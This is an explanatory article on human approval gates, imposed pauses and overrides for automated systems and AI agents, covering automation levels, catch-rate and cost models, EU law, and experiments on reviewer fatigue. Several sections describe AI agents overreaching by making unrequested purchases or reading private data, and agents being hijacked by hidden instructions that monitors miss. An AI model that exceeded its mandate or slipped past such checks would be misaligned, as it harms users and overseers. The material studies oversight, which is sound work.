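# Human approval gates and imposed pauses on automated systems: effects on performance and on operators' sense of control

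## What approval gates, imposed pauses and overrides are

An approval gate is a step at which an automated system cannot act until a person approves. An imposed pause is a delay or halt that rules require of the system or the person running it, whether or not anyone asks for it. An override is a person's decision to replace the system's output with another. The operator is the person who supervises the system and may approve, stop or change what it does. Pilots, pharmacists and stock traders have worked with such steps for decades. Anyone with a laptop can now encounter them when using AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software.

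Suppose a programmer tells an agent to clear out a project folder, and the agent writes and runs code that reaches a command to delete a file. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes one way to handle this. The developer marks certain operations in advance as needing approval. When the agent's code reaches one of them, the software running the code records the operation and its arguments (here, "delete" and the file's name) and stops before carrying it out. The operator then sees the pending request. If the operator approves, the software restarts the code, uses a log to fill in the completed steps instead of repeating them, deletes the file and continues. If the operator refuses, the file stays where it is and the agent does whatever its developer wrote for that case. The guide's worked example is creating an issue on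 the code-hosting site GitHub, but it also lists deletions, payments and messages to outsiders among the operations that need oversight.

The operator may also not answer at all. For expense claims, the guide's sample code schedules a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after 24. If seven days pass without an answer, the run can end in an error and the claim goes unpaid, as if the operator had refused it. The developer sets this default in a few lines of code, and could as easily have the system approve unanswered claims.

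A person is brought in because the safety of an action can depend on things that the user knows or can find out, but that no list of forbidden commands contains. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, use a very similar example, an instruction to delete all the temporary files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has organised the project and what they still need from it. Of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in the paper's survey, as of April 2026, 15 included approval at the moment of action, and all 21 kept some role for a human, if only in setting limits beforehand on which folders and services the agent could reach.

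### The main forms

Gates, pauses and overrides differ mostly in how much a single answer covers and in what happens when no answer comes.

| Form | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The action does not happen | A coding agent asks before each file change and each command |
| Approval of a plan | Nothing starts | An agent lists twelve steps, the operator accepts the list, and the agent runs all twelve |
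| Approval above a risk threshold | Small actions go ahead, large ones wait | An expense program pays claims under $500 and holds the rest for a manager |
| Veto window | The action happens when the window closes | A mail program sends a message after 30 seconds unless the writer cancels |
| Hard stop | The block stays | A prescribing program refuses a drug until a pharmacist releases it |
| Soft stop | The warning stays until the operator dismisses it | The same program warns of a mild interaction, and the doctor clicks past |
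| Timed delay | The action becomes possible when the time is up | A bank holds the first transfer to a new payee for a day |
| Full halt | Everything stays stopped until the restart conditions hold | An exchange suspends all trading after a steep fall in prices |
| Override that needs a reason or a supervisor's consent | The system's output stands | A caseworker who rejects a computed risk score must write down why |

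Plan approval spares the operator eleven interruptions out of twelve, but the operator has to judge the plan before all the relevant facts are known. Wang and colleagues point out that users cannot specify in advance every permission an agent will need, because new sub-goals arise during the work and the agent has to replan. Within twenty minutes, an approved plan may no longer describe what the agent is doing well. Similarly, one click on the "always allow" button found in many agents turns approval of a single action into standing permission for every later action of that kind, and Wang and colleagues found no principled mechanism for narrowing that permission again.

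With a risk threshold, someone has to decide what counts as risky. Cloudflare advises developers to require confirmation only for actions with meaningful consequences, such as payments, emails and changes to data. Sorting actions by type is easy but crude, since it treats deleting a scratch file the same as deleting the only copy of a manuscript.

Hard and soft stops differ in who can lift the block. An operator can dismiss a soft stop alone, however alarming its message looks, but a hard stop stays until someone else lifts it or the facts change. The strictest gates require approval from several people. For example, Cloudflare's sample code for sensitive operations counts approvals until it has enough and rejects a second approval from the same user.

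A timed delay also makes everyone wait, but it ends after a set time whether or not anyone has considered the decision, while a gate ends only when someone answers or it times out. Most of the forms in the table slow the system down, but an override that needs a written reason slows the operator down, and only when the operator disagrees with the machine. That can be a sensible safeguard if the machine is right more often than the operator, or an unhelpful bias toward the machine if the operator is right more often.

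### Levels of automation

Most of these distinctions are older than AI agents and come from research on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a computer does the moment-to-moment steering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Its lasting contribution was a ten-level scale of automation.

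At level 1 the person makes every decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then picks one, but the person can ignore it. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it chooses, tells the person in time to stop it, and goes ahead unless stopped. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the person.

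An approval gate is level 5 and a veto window is level 6. Aviation researchers call the first management by consent and the second management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation may not act until the operator agrees. For example, the flight computer proposes a new descent path and waits for the pilot to press a key. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator objects. The computer starts the descent at the point it has calculated, and the pilot steps in only if something looks wrong.

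Management by consent and management by exception are only one level apart on the scale, but inattention affects them very differently. A distracted operator delays the system's actions under management by consent but lets them all proceed under management by exception. This difference narrows if the operator under management by consent approves actions out of habit, because a reflexive yes lets through the same actions as silence does under management by exception.

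The scale has drawn a lot of criticism, including from Sheridan, one of its inventors, who remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. This helps describe systems like the file-deleting agent, which searches the folder without supervision and needs permission only for the last step.

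Another limitation, which matters more for gates on AI agents, is that the scale describes a single decision and doesn't account for the number of requests. One request per flight and one request every forty seconds are both level 5. Wang and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks an agent to reorganise an application's login code. This single task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change, command and call to another service. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as such requests pile up.

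### Measuring a gate

A gate's approval rate is the share of requests that operators approve, rightly or wrongly, and it is the easiest measure to collect. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions the gate stops. A false stop is a correct action that the gate blocks. Delay is the time a request spends waiting, and throughput is the amount of work the system and its operator finish in an hour or a day. The final outcome is what happens to whatever the gate protects, such as files or a patient.

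A gate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A hundred requests at 20 seconds each take 33 minutes of the operator's time, but the agent may lose little throughput if it works on something else while it waits. An agent that is blocked from deleting a file may delete it with a different command, and the gate's recorded catch rate would still be perfect. A wrongly approved deletion may do no harm if there is a backup.

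The approval rate is the measure most open to misreading. Here are four invented gates, each with 100 requests:

| Case | Harmful requests | Correct actions approved | Harmful actions approved | Approval rate | Catch rate | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator | 4 | 95 | 0 | 95% | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Operator who rejects five requests at random | 4 | 91 | 4 | 95% | 0 of 4 | 5 |
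| System that makes no mistakes | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | nothing to catch | 0 |
| System that is often wrong | 30 | 70 | 25 | 95% | 5 of 30 | 0 |

An operator who rejects five of 100 requests at random has the same approval rate as a careful operator who rejects five. If four of the requests are harmful, the random operator will miss all four about 81% of the time. When a system makes no mistakes, approving everything is the right policy, so a 100% approval rate doesn't show how closely the operator read the requests.

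A high approval rate does show that review is failing when the system is often wrong, because an operator who rejects only five requests can catch at most five harmful actions. If *a* is the approval rate and *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, the catch rate cannot exceed (1 − *a*)/*h*. With *a* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.30, the ceiling is about 17%, however skilled the operator. With *h* = 0.04, the formula gives more than 100%, so the approval rate places no limit on the catch rate. An approval rate is therefore evidence about the quality of review only when combined with an estimate of how many requests should have been rejected.

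Logs rarely contain that estimate. The audit table in Cloudflare's sample code has columns for the task, the decision, the person, the time and an optional reason, but not for whether the decision was right. An analyst could use it to compute an approval rate but not a catch rate. Experimenters can measure the catch rate by planting a known number of errors, though this makes the task more artificial.

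### Control and the feeling of control

Effective control is the operator's ability to change the outcome, while the sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its result. Researchers measure effective control by testing what the operator's choices change, for instance by comparing results with and without the operator's input or by counting how many planted errors the operator stops in time. They measure the sense of agency by asking people how much they felt they caused a result, or indirectly through temporal binding, the shortening of the perceived interval between an action and its effect.

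Operators' sense of control can differ from their actual control. A person who presses a disconnected button may feel in charge, while a person with a working veto may feel like a bystander because the machine does everything and they never use the veto. An approval gate can easily make operators feel in control when they are not. If a request comes with too little information or time, the operator still clicks and sees the action follow, but without exercising any judgement.

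Cloudflare's guide lists safety and trust as reasons to add a gate, the second because users feel more confident when they can approve critical actions, but it offers no data for either. A gate could make users more confident without catching any unsafe actions, and a survey of user satisfaction would not reveal this.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware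 of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Two of the listed abilities correspond to forms in the table above. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation. The overseer must also be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because cutting the power, which is a safe way to stop a scoring program, is dangerous when a machine is holding something heavy.

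Article 14 requires that people be able to override and halt most high-risk systems, but not that anyone approve each action beforehand. It does require an approval gate for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

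None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days beforehand, according to the National Law Review. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the EU safety laws in Annex I already cover, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were running late. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended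 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

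## When an approval gate is worth its cost

A gate adds a cost to every action but saves money only when it stops a harmful one. To compare the cost and the saving for a single action, let *h* be the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that the gate stops, and *L* the loss when a harmful action goes ahead. Let *r* be the cost of the operator's time for one review, *d* the cost of the delay, *f* the share of correct actions that the gate blocks, and *b* the cost of blocking a correct action.

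Without a gate, the expected loss from one action is *h·L*. With a gate, the organisation pays *r* + *d* whatever the action turns out to be. Some harmful actions still get through, at an expected cost of *h*(1 − *c*)*L*, and false stops add (1 − *h*)·*f·b*. The gate is therefore cheaper than no gate when

*h·c·L* > *r* + *d* + (1 − *h*)·*f·b*

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions a day, two of which would each cause a $2,000 loss. An operator who costs $60 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing each action, so the reviews cost about $167 a day. Delay costs nothing because the agent has other work to do while it waits. The operator wrongly blocks 1% of the 998 correct actions at $5 each, which adds about $50. The gate therefore costs about $217 a day, and it breaks even if the operator catches about 5.4% of the harmful actions, which would otherwise cost $4,000 a day.

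That is a low bar, and a fairly inattentive operator would clear it. But it depends heavily on the inputs, as these variations on the same invented example show:

| What changes | Daily cost of the gate | Harm at stake per day | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $217 | $4,000 | 5.4% |
| A review takes a minute | $1,050 | $4,000 | 26% |
| A false stop costs $50 | $666 | $4,000 | 17% |
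| Each delay costs 50 cents | $717 | $4,000 | 18% |
| A backup limits each loss to $50 | $217 | $100 | none: the gate never pays |
| One action in 10,000 is harmful | $217 | $200 | none: the gate never pays |

Having a backup makes the most difference. If restoring a deleted file costs $50, even a perfect operator saves only $100 a day, less than half of what the gate costs. This is a reason to reserve gates for actions that nobody can undo.

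In practice, *L* is the hardest number to find, so it can help to solve the condition for *L* and see how large the average loss must be to justify the gate. In the original example, if the operator catches half the harmful actions, the gate is worth its cost once the average loss exceeds about $217. The condition uses only averages, so a firm that one very large loss would bankrupt has good reason to pay for a gate that fails this test.

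### Reviewing only some of the actions

Suppose a filter sends only 50 of the 1,000 actions to the operator, and those 50 include 80% of the harmful ones (1.6 on an average day). Review time falls from two hours and 47 minutes to just over eight minutes. The gate costs about $11 a day and breaks even at a catch rate of about 0.3%.

At equal catch rates, reviewing every action usually saves more than reviewing only the short list of 50. An operator who catches 90% of the harmful actions they see saves about $3,383 a day, after costs, by reviewing everything and about $2,869 by reviewing the short list. The other 950 actions carry about 84 cents of expected harm each and cost about 22 cents each to review, so reviewing them saves money if the operator catches more than about 26% of that harm.

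The case for the short list depends on the catch rate falling as the number of requests grows. Reviewing only the 50 saves more if reading all 1,000 requests lowers the operator's catch rate from 90% to below 77%. Each extra request then takes attention away from every other request, an effect that the condition for a single action leaves out. Adding one of the milder actions to the list of 50 gains about 54 cents after costs, but that gain disappears if the addition lowers the catch rate on the existing list by as little as 0.017 percentage points.

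Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this kind of decline on 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds its capacity. Its accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of actions let 22% through. With a capacity of ten, full review let 69% through, and the best setting, which sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, let 56% through.

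With the same fatigue curve and a capacity of 50, the average catch rate over the 1,000 actions above would be about 26%. Full review would then save about $806 a day and the short list about $3,189. However, Turan assumed the curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and the curve treats a fresh reviewer as perfect, which makes the short list look better than it is. The next section covers an experiment with 1,053 participants that measured fatigue directly.

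Another argument for partial review doesn't depend on operator fatigue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of a review with the expected harm of an unreviewed action. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm exceeds the review cost, and none otherwise. This is the same as the break-even condition when the operator is perfect and there are no delays or false stops.

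If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, the harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. The share that minimizes review costs and harm combined is (review cost − harm) / (2β × harm), where β measures how strongly errors spread, provided the result lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual and includes no estimate of β from real systems, but it explains why spot checks can make sense for an agent whose individual mistakes do too little harm to justify a gate.

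### Queues and the price of a minute

The example assumed that delay does no harm, which is reasonable only while the operator keeps up with reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review as a queue. If ρ is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ). This ratio is 1 when the operator is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The average wait also grows when some reviews take much longer than others.

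Reviewing the requests of the agent with 1,000 actions takes up about 35% of its operator's eight-hour day. If requests arrive at random, each waits about three seconds on average. With a second such agent, the wait rises to about 11 seconds. With a third, the reviews need 104% of the working day, so the queue keeps growing. Delay can far outweigh everything else in the calculation if one stop makes many people wait, as when an exchange halts a market.

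Queues also change how carefully a sensible operator reads. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of missing an error falls with review time *t* as

*p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>∞</sub> + (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>∞</sub>)·e<sup>−κ*t*</sup>

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that an error survives with no review, *p*<sub>∞</sub> is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, and κ is the reviewer's skill. The first seconds of review therefore catch the most errors. When the queue is long, an extra minute on one item delays everything behind it, so the reviewer does best to check fewer items and spend less time on each. Even an operator who never tires will then scrutinize less under load. An employer who sees hasty approvals may need another reviewer or fewer requests, because telling people to concentrate won't shorten the queue.

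Prompts that explain little have a similar effect, because reviewers catch fewer problems in the same amount of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so a reviewer who spent ten seconds reading the command carefully would catch almost nothing.

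### Why operators look less at a reliable system

As a system improves, *h* falls and each review prevents less harm. In the running example, once fewer than about one action in 9,200 is harmful, the gate costs more than it saves even if the operator catches every error. Careful review can stop being worthwhile for the operator long before that. Suppose the blame for a $2,000 loss would be as bad for the operator as losing $20. If two actions in 1,000 are harmful, reading each one carefully spares the operator at most four cents' worth of blame on average but takes 17 cents' worth of their time. An operator acting only in their own interest would approve without reading, although the employer would want them to read.

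Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built the standard economic model of this problem. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project and proposes it, while the boss decides how much effort to spend on finding out which project is best. If she finds out, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because it is probably better than nothing and she would do worse choosing a project without information. She still has formal authority, but the subordinate now has real authority.

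Let *B* be the value of the boss's best project, α the fraction of that value she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite project, and *e* the chance that the subordinate has found a project to propose. She gets *B* if she informs herself and α*eB* on average if she doesn't, so the gain from looking is (1 − α*e*)*B*. She adds effort until the burden of a little more would equal the expected benefit. She has little reason to check a competent subordinate who wants much the same things as she does, because α*e* is then close to 1. With *B* = $100, looking is worth $50 when α*e* is 0.5 and $5 when it is 0.95.

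Aghion and Tirole identify two other pressures that apply to approval gates:

- **Overload.** The cost of the boss's effort depends on the total she spends across all her subordinates. If nothing else changes, four subordinates each get a quarter of the attention that one would.
- **Urgency.** Imagine a repair that is useful only until a deadline, so that every minute of checking is a minute without it. If approving unread gives the boss 90% of the value on average, and she has a 50% chance per minute of working out the best option, checking isn't worth starting with less than 18 minutes to go.

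In the original model, overload can be worth the loss of control because a subordinate who expects less interference from the boss works harder on proposals. Software seems unlikely to respond this way. If an agent's quality doesn't depend on how often people overrule it, overload reduces control without this benefit.

They also consider a boss who lets the subordinate go ahead and can reverse the decision afterwards at some loss. She reverses it only when the mistake is serious enough to justify that loss, so nobody waits for approval, but minor mistakes stand. Reversing decisions afterwards works well for an agent editing files under version control and badly for one sending emails.

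*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a person working with an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability *E*, without effort. The person chooses how hard to look for a good option. In the version closest to an approval gate, the person makes the final decision and uses the AI's recommendation if their own search fails. As *E* rises, the person loses less by not searching, so they put in less effort.

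This example uses one of the paper's cost functions, in which effort falls one for one with *E* when the person is equally happy with the AI's choice. The person's own choice is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the best option.

| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Chance that the person finds an option | Value to the organisation, as a share of the best option |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 80% |
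| 40% | 60% | 64% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 89% |

In this setting, a mediocre AI leaves the organisation worse off than no AI, and an AI helps only when it decides better than the person would unaided. The person's effort falls even further if the AI makes the final decision. Athey and colleagues conclude that, to keep the person attentive, an organisation may sensibly leave them in charge when the AI decides better, or even choose a less reliable AI. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the ideal "unreliable" AI as one that errs often enough to keep its human colleagues alert.

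In the basic model, though, the AI either finds the right option or recommends nothing, so the person only fills gaps, while a gate is mainly for catching confident mistakes. The fall in effort should also occur at a gate, but the table's values don't apply, because an unread approval can do harm that a missing recommendation would not. Deliberately weakening the system also seems an inefficient way to keep reviewers attentive. Planting 20 harmless test errors among the 1,000 daily requests would raise the share of bad requests from one in 500 to about one in 46, for about $3 of review time. Whether that improves the catch rate would need to be tested.

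It is hard to tell whether reviewers who inspect less are careless or have good reason to trust the work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code by AI agents approved more over time and commented 28% less. The paper leans towards habit as the explanation, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, a rational boss who trusts a subordinate more also inspects less. Less commenting is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless we also know how many errors got through.

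*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that in 80 of them, users had automatic approval switched on, bypassing the approval gate entirely. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have to answer.

### Where to put checks in a long task

The calculations so far treat actions as separate, but an agent's steps usually build on each other. If the agent picks the wrong date in step 2, every later booking is wrong too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ask where to place checks in such tasks to minimize the time a user spends getting a correct result.

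They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most followed the same sequence:

1. **Confirm.** The user checks whether the current result looks right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it doesn't, the user goes back to the last point known to be correct and inspects each step until they find the first error.
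3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent what went wrong.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from the faulty step onwards.

A check near the end saves on confirmations but makes diagnosis and redoing longer if something went wrong early. To balance these, the model computes *T*(*i*, *j*), the expected time to finish if the user knows that everything up to step *i* is correct and next checks after step *j*:

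*T*(*i*, *j*) = *K* + *P·V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*)·[(*m* − *i*)·*D* + *F* + (*j* − *m* + 1)·*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*K* is the time for one confirmation. *P* is the chance that all the steps since *i* are correct, in which case the user carries on from *j*. *V* is the expected time remaining from a given step if all later checks are in the best places. The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *Q*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*. If it is, the user inspects *m* − *i* steps, taking *D* each, takes *F* to explain the correction, waits for *j* − *m* + 1 steps to run again, taking *R* each, and continues from step *m* − 1. The formula leaves out the time for the agent's first attempt because it is the same wherever the checks go.

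The solver works backwards from the last step, choosing the *j* with the lowest expected time at each point. It can ignore *F* because someone has to explain every error, no matter when it is found.

The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The best plan is to check after step 2 and again after step 5. At the first check there is a 49% chance that both steps are right, a 30% chance that step 1 is wrong and a 21% chance that step 2 is the first error. Either error costs three units to diagnose and redo. The expected remaining time is 3.22 units from a verified step 2 and 5.48 from a verified step 1, so the total *T* satisfies

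*T* = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (3 + *T*) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48)

which gives about 7.5 units. Checking after every step would take about 9.0, and checking only at the end about 9.7. The early check pays because the first two steps are the least reliable and three more steps depend on them. The plan also adapts to what the user finds. If step 2 turns out to be wrong, the next check moves up to step 3.

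### The test with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, supervised a simulated agent on three tasks: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and cooking in the video game Overcooked (16 steps). Each participant did every task under both arrangements, plus one extra trial without an error. The content of a task differed between the two arrangements, but the error was in the same place. The errors copied real agent failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock.

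Scheduled checks cut average completion time by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds with confirmation only at the end to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to review. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redoing by 22%.

The timing of the error mattered more than the task. Scheduled checks saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing and little work was left to save.

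In the survey afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. However, sessions lasted about 15 minutes, while six trials at the reported average would take almost 25. So participants may not have sat through all the time the agent spent working that was included in the totals, which could have affected how disruptive the checks felt.

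The 13.5% saving also applies only to runs that contain an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs on each task would have no errors, and in those runs the extra checks only add time. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller, unless early errors were more common than in the test.

A bigger gap is that nobody in the experiment approved every step. The researchers used a single final check as their baseline because they found it was the usual arrangement. But most of the systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed can ask for approval at the moment of action, and their users would want to know how scheduled checks compare with constant prompts. Zhou and colleagues simulated checks at random steps, at rates from about one per task to nearly every step. Completion time was high at both extremes, and their schedule was slightly faster than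 the best random rate. The simulation supports the model's arithmetic, but it can't show how people behave after many prompts.

The model also assumes a catch rate of 100%, meaning that users always find the error when they check. In the study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. The model measures loss only in time, so sending an email to the wrong person counts the same as clicking the wrong menu if both take ten seconds to redo. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

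As agents improve, the model places fewer checks, which can leave an action unreviewed until it is too late to stop. In a simulated 16-step task, the model places a check after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only at the end when each succeeds 99% of the time. If step 9 sends a payment, that final check comes seven steps after the payment is sent.

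## Experiments in which people approve or reject a machine's output

Calculating whether a gate breaks even requires a catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Zhou and colleagues assumed a rate of 100% in their timing model. In recent experiments with planted errors, people caught between about one in seven and about three in four.

### Consent, exception and adding a person to an AI

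Long before AI agents existed, aviation researchers compared management by consent, in which the machine waits for approval, with management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator vetoes it. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper asked twelve people to find targets with one, two or four simulated drones, using manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Some participants received advice that was wrong 5% of the time, without any warning. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Twelve people are too few to settle much, but the result gave designers a reason to prefer requiring approval to allowing a veto.

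Olson and Sarter's *Automation Management Strategies* (2000) was a survey of airline pilots, not an experiment. Pilots generally preferred automation that needed their consent to act, though less so when they were busy or short of time. A year later, the same researchers tested consent in a simulator, where thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents. Each descent contained a conflict that the pilots could have noticed before agreeing to the automation's proposal. They often missed it, especially under time pressure, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. The same problem arises today when an AI agent overreaches by doing more than the user asked for.

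Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People helped by an AI did better than people alone, but the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision.

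The AI systems in those experiments are now old. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final say should lower average accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. A gate can still be worthwhile on those tasks because it is meant to stop a few serious errors, and errors all weigh the same in average accuracy.

### Catching one dangerous command

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) cites approval fatigue as the reason for creating an alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic compared auto mode with human review before making it the default in August 2026, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)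 describes the test.

An outside research firm supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

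People caught few commands that the classifier missed. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people rejected, and people rejected only six of the 116 that it let through. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, raising the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have rejected about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the classifier may also have been harder for people to recognise. The 89.6% figure assumes that reviewers would behave the same if a classifier screened commands first. They might pay more attention if it left them with three requests a day instead of a hundred.

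Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even the testers' early rate was below the 20% minimum that Turan set for the simulated reviewer. Fatigue may explain the 12-point drop, but not the 83% of dangerous commands they missed early on.

Even the 12 points may not be entirely due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the vendor made it after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more of those who click quickly.

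The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who understood that a command would wipe a disk might have approved it anyway, reasonably assuming that the disk belonged to a test machine. This would make 13.6% too low for programmers whose own files are at risk. However, knowing that someone was watching could have raised the rate.

The comparison with the classifier deserves more suspicion than the human catch rate does. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had built to block destructive and irreversible actions, and most of the planted commands were presumably of that kind. It also reports no false-stop rate for the classifier or the human reviewers. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 planted commands but been useless. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that in earlier Anthropic benchmarks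 the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real traffic and missed 17% of real cases of overreach. For an agent taking 1,000 actions a day, 0.4% is about four false stops, which most users would tolerate. But those figures come from a different test, so they don't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the August sessions.

There has been little independent comment. The most useful is Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, and notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He is more doubtful about the announcement's claim that none of 720 attempts to hijack the newest Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in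 auto mode, and wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a malicious tool, and can't see how any version of auto mode could stop that. A human reviewer would probably approve the command too, since it looks like ordinary setup.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That may be good advice, but the experiment can't support it, because nothing in the test was high-stakes.

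### Approving everything, model review and rules set in advance

If people are poor at answering hundreds of prompts, a model could answer most of them, or people could decide by category beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both remedies with approval of every action. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry.

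They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of its 18 actions, the day's tasks required 11, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Every participant saw the same plain descriptions, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and each worked under one of three designs:

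- **Approve everything.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** A language model had judged each action in advance. It let eight through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

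| | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach requests that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

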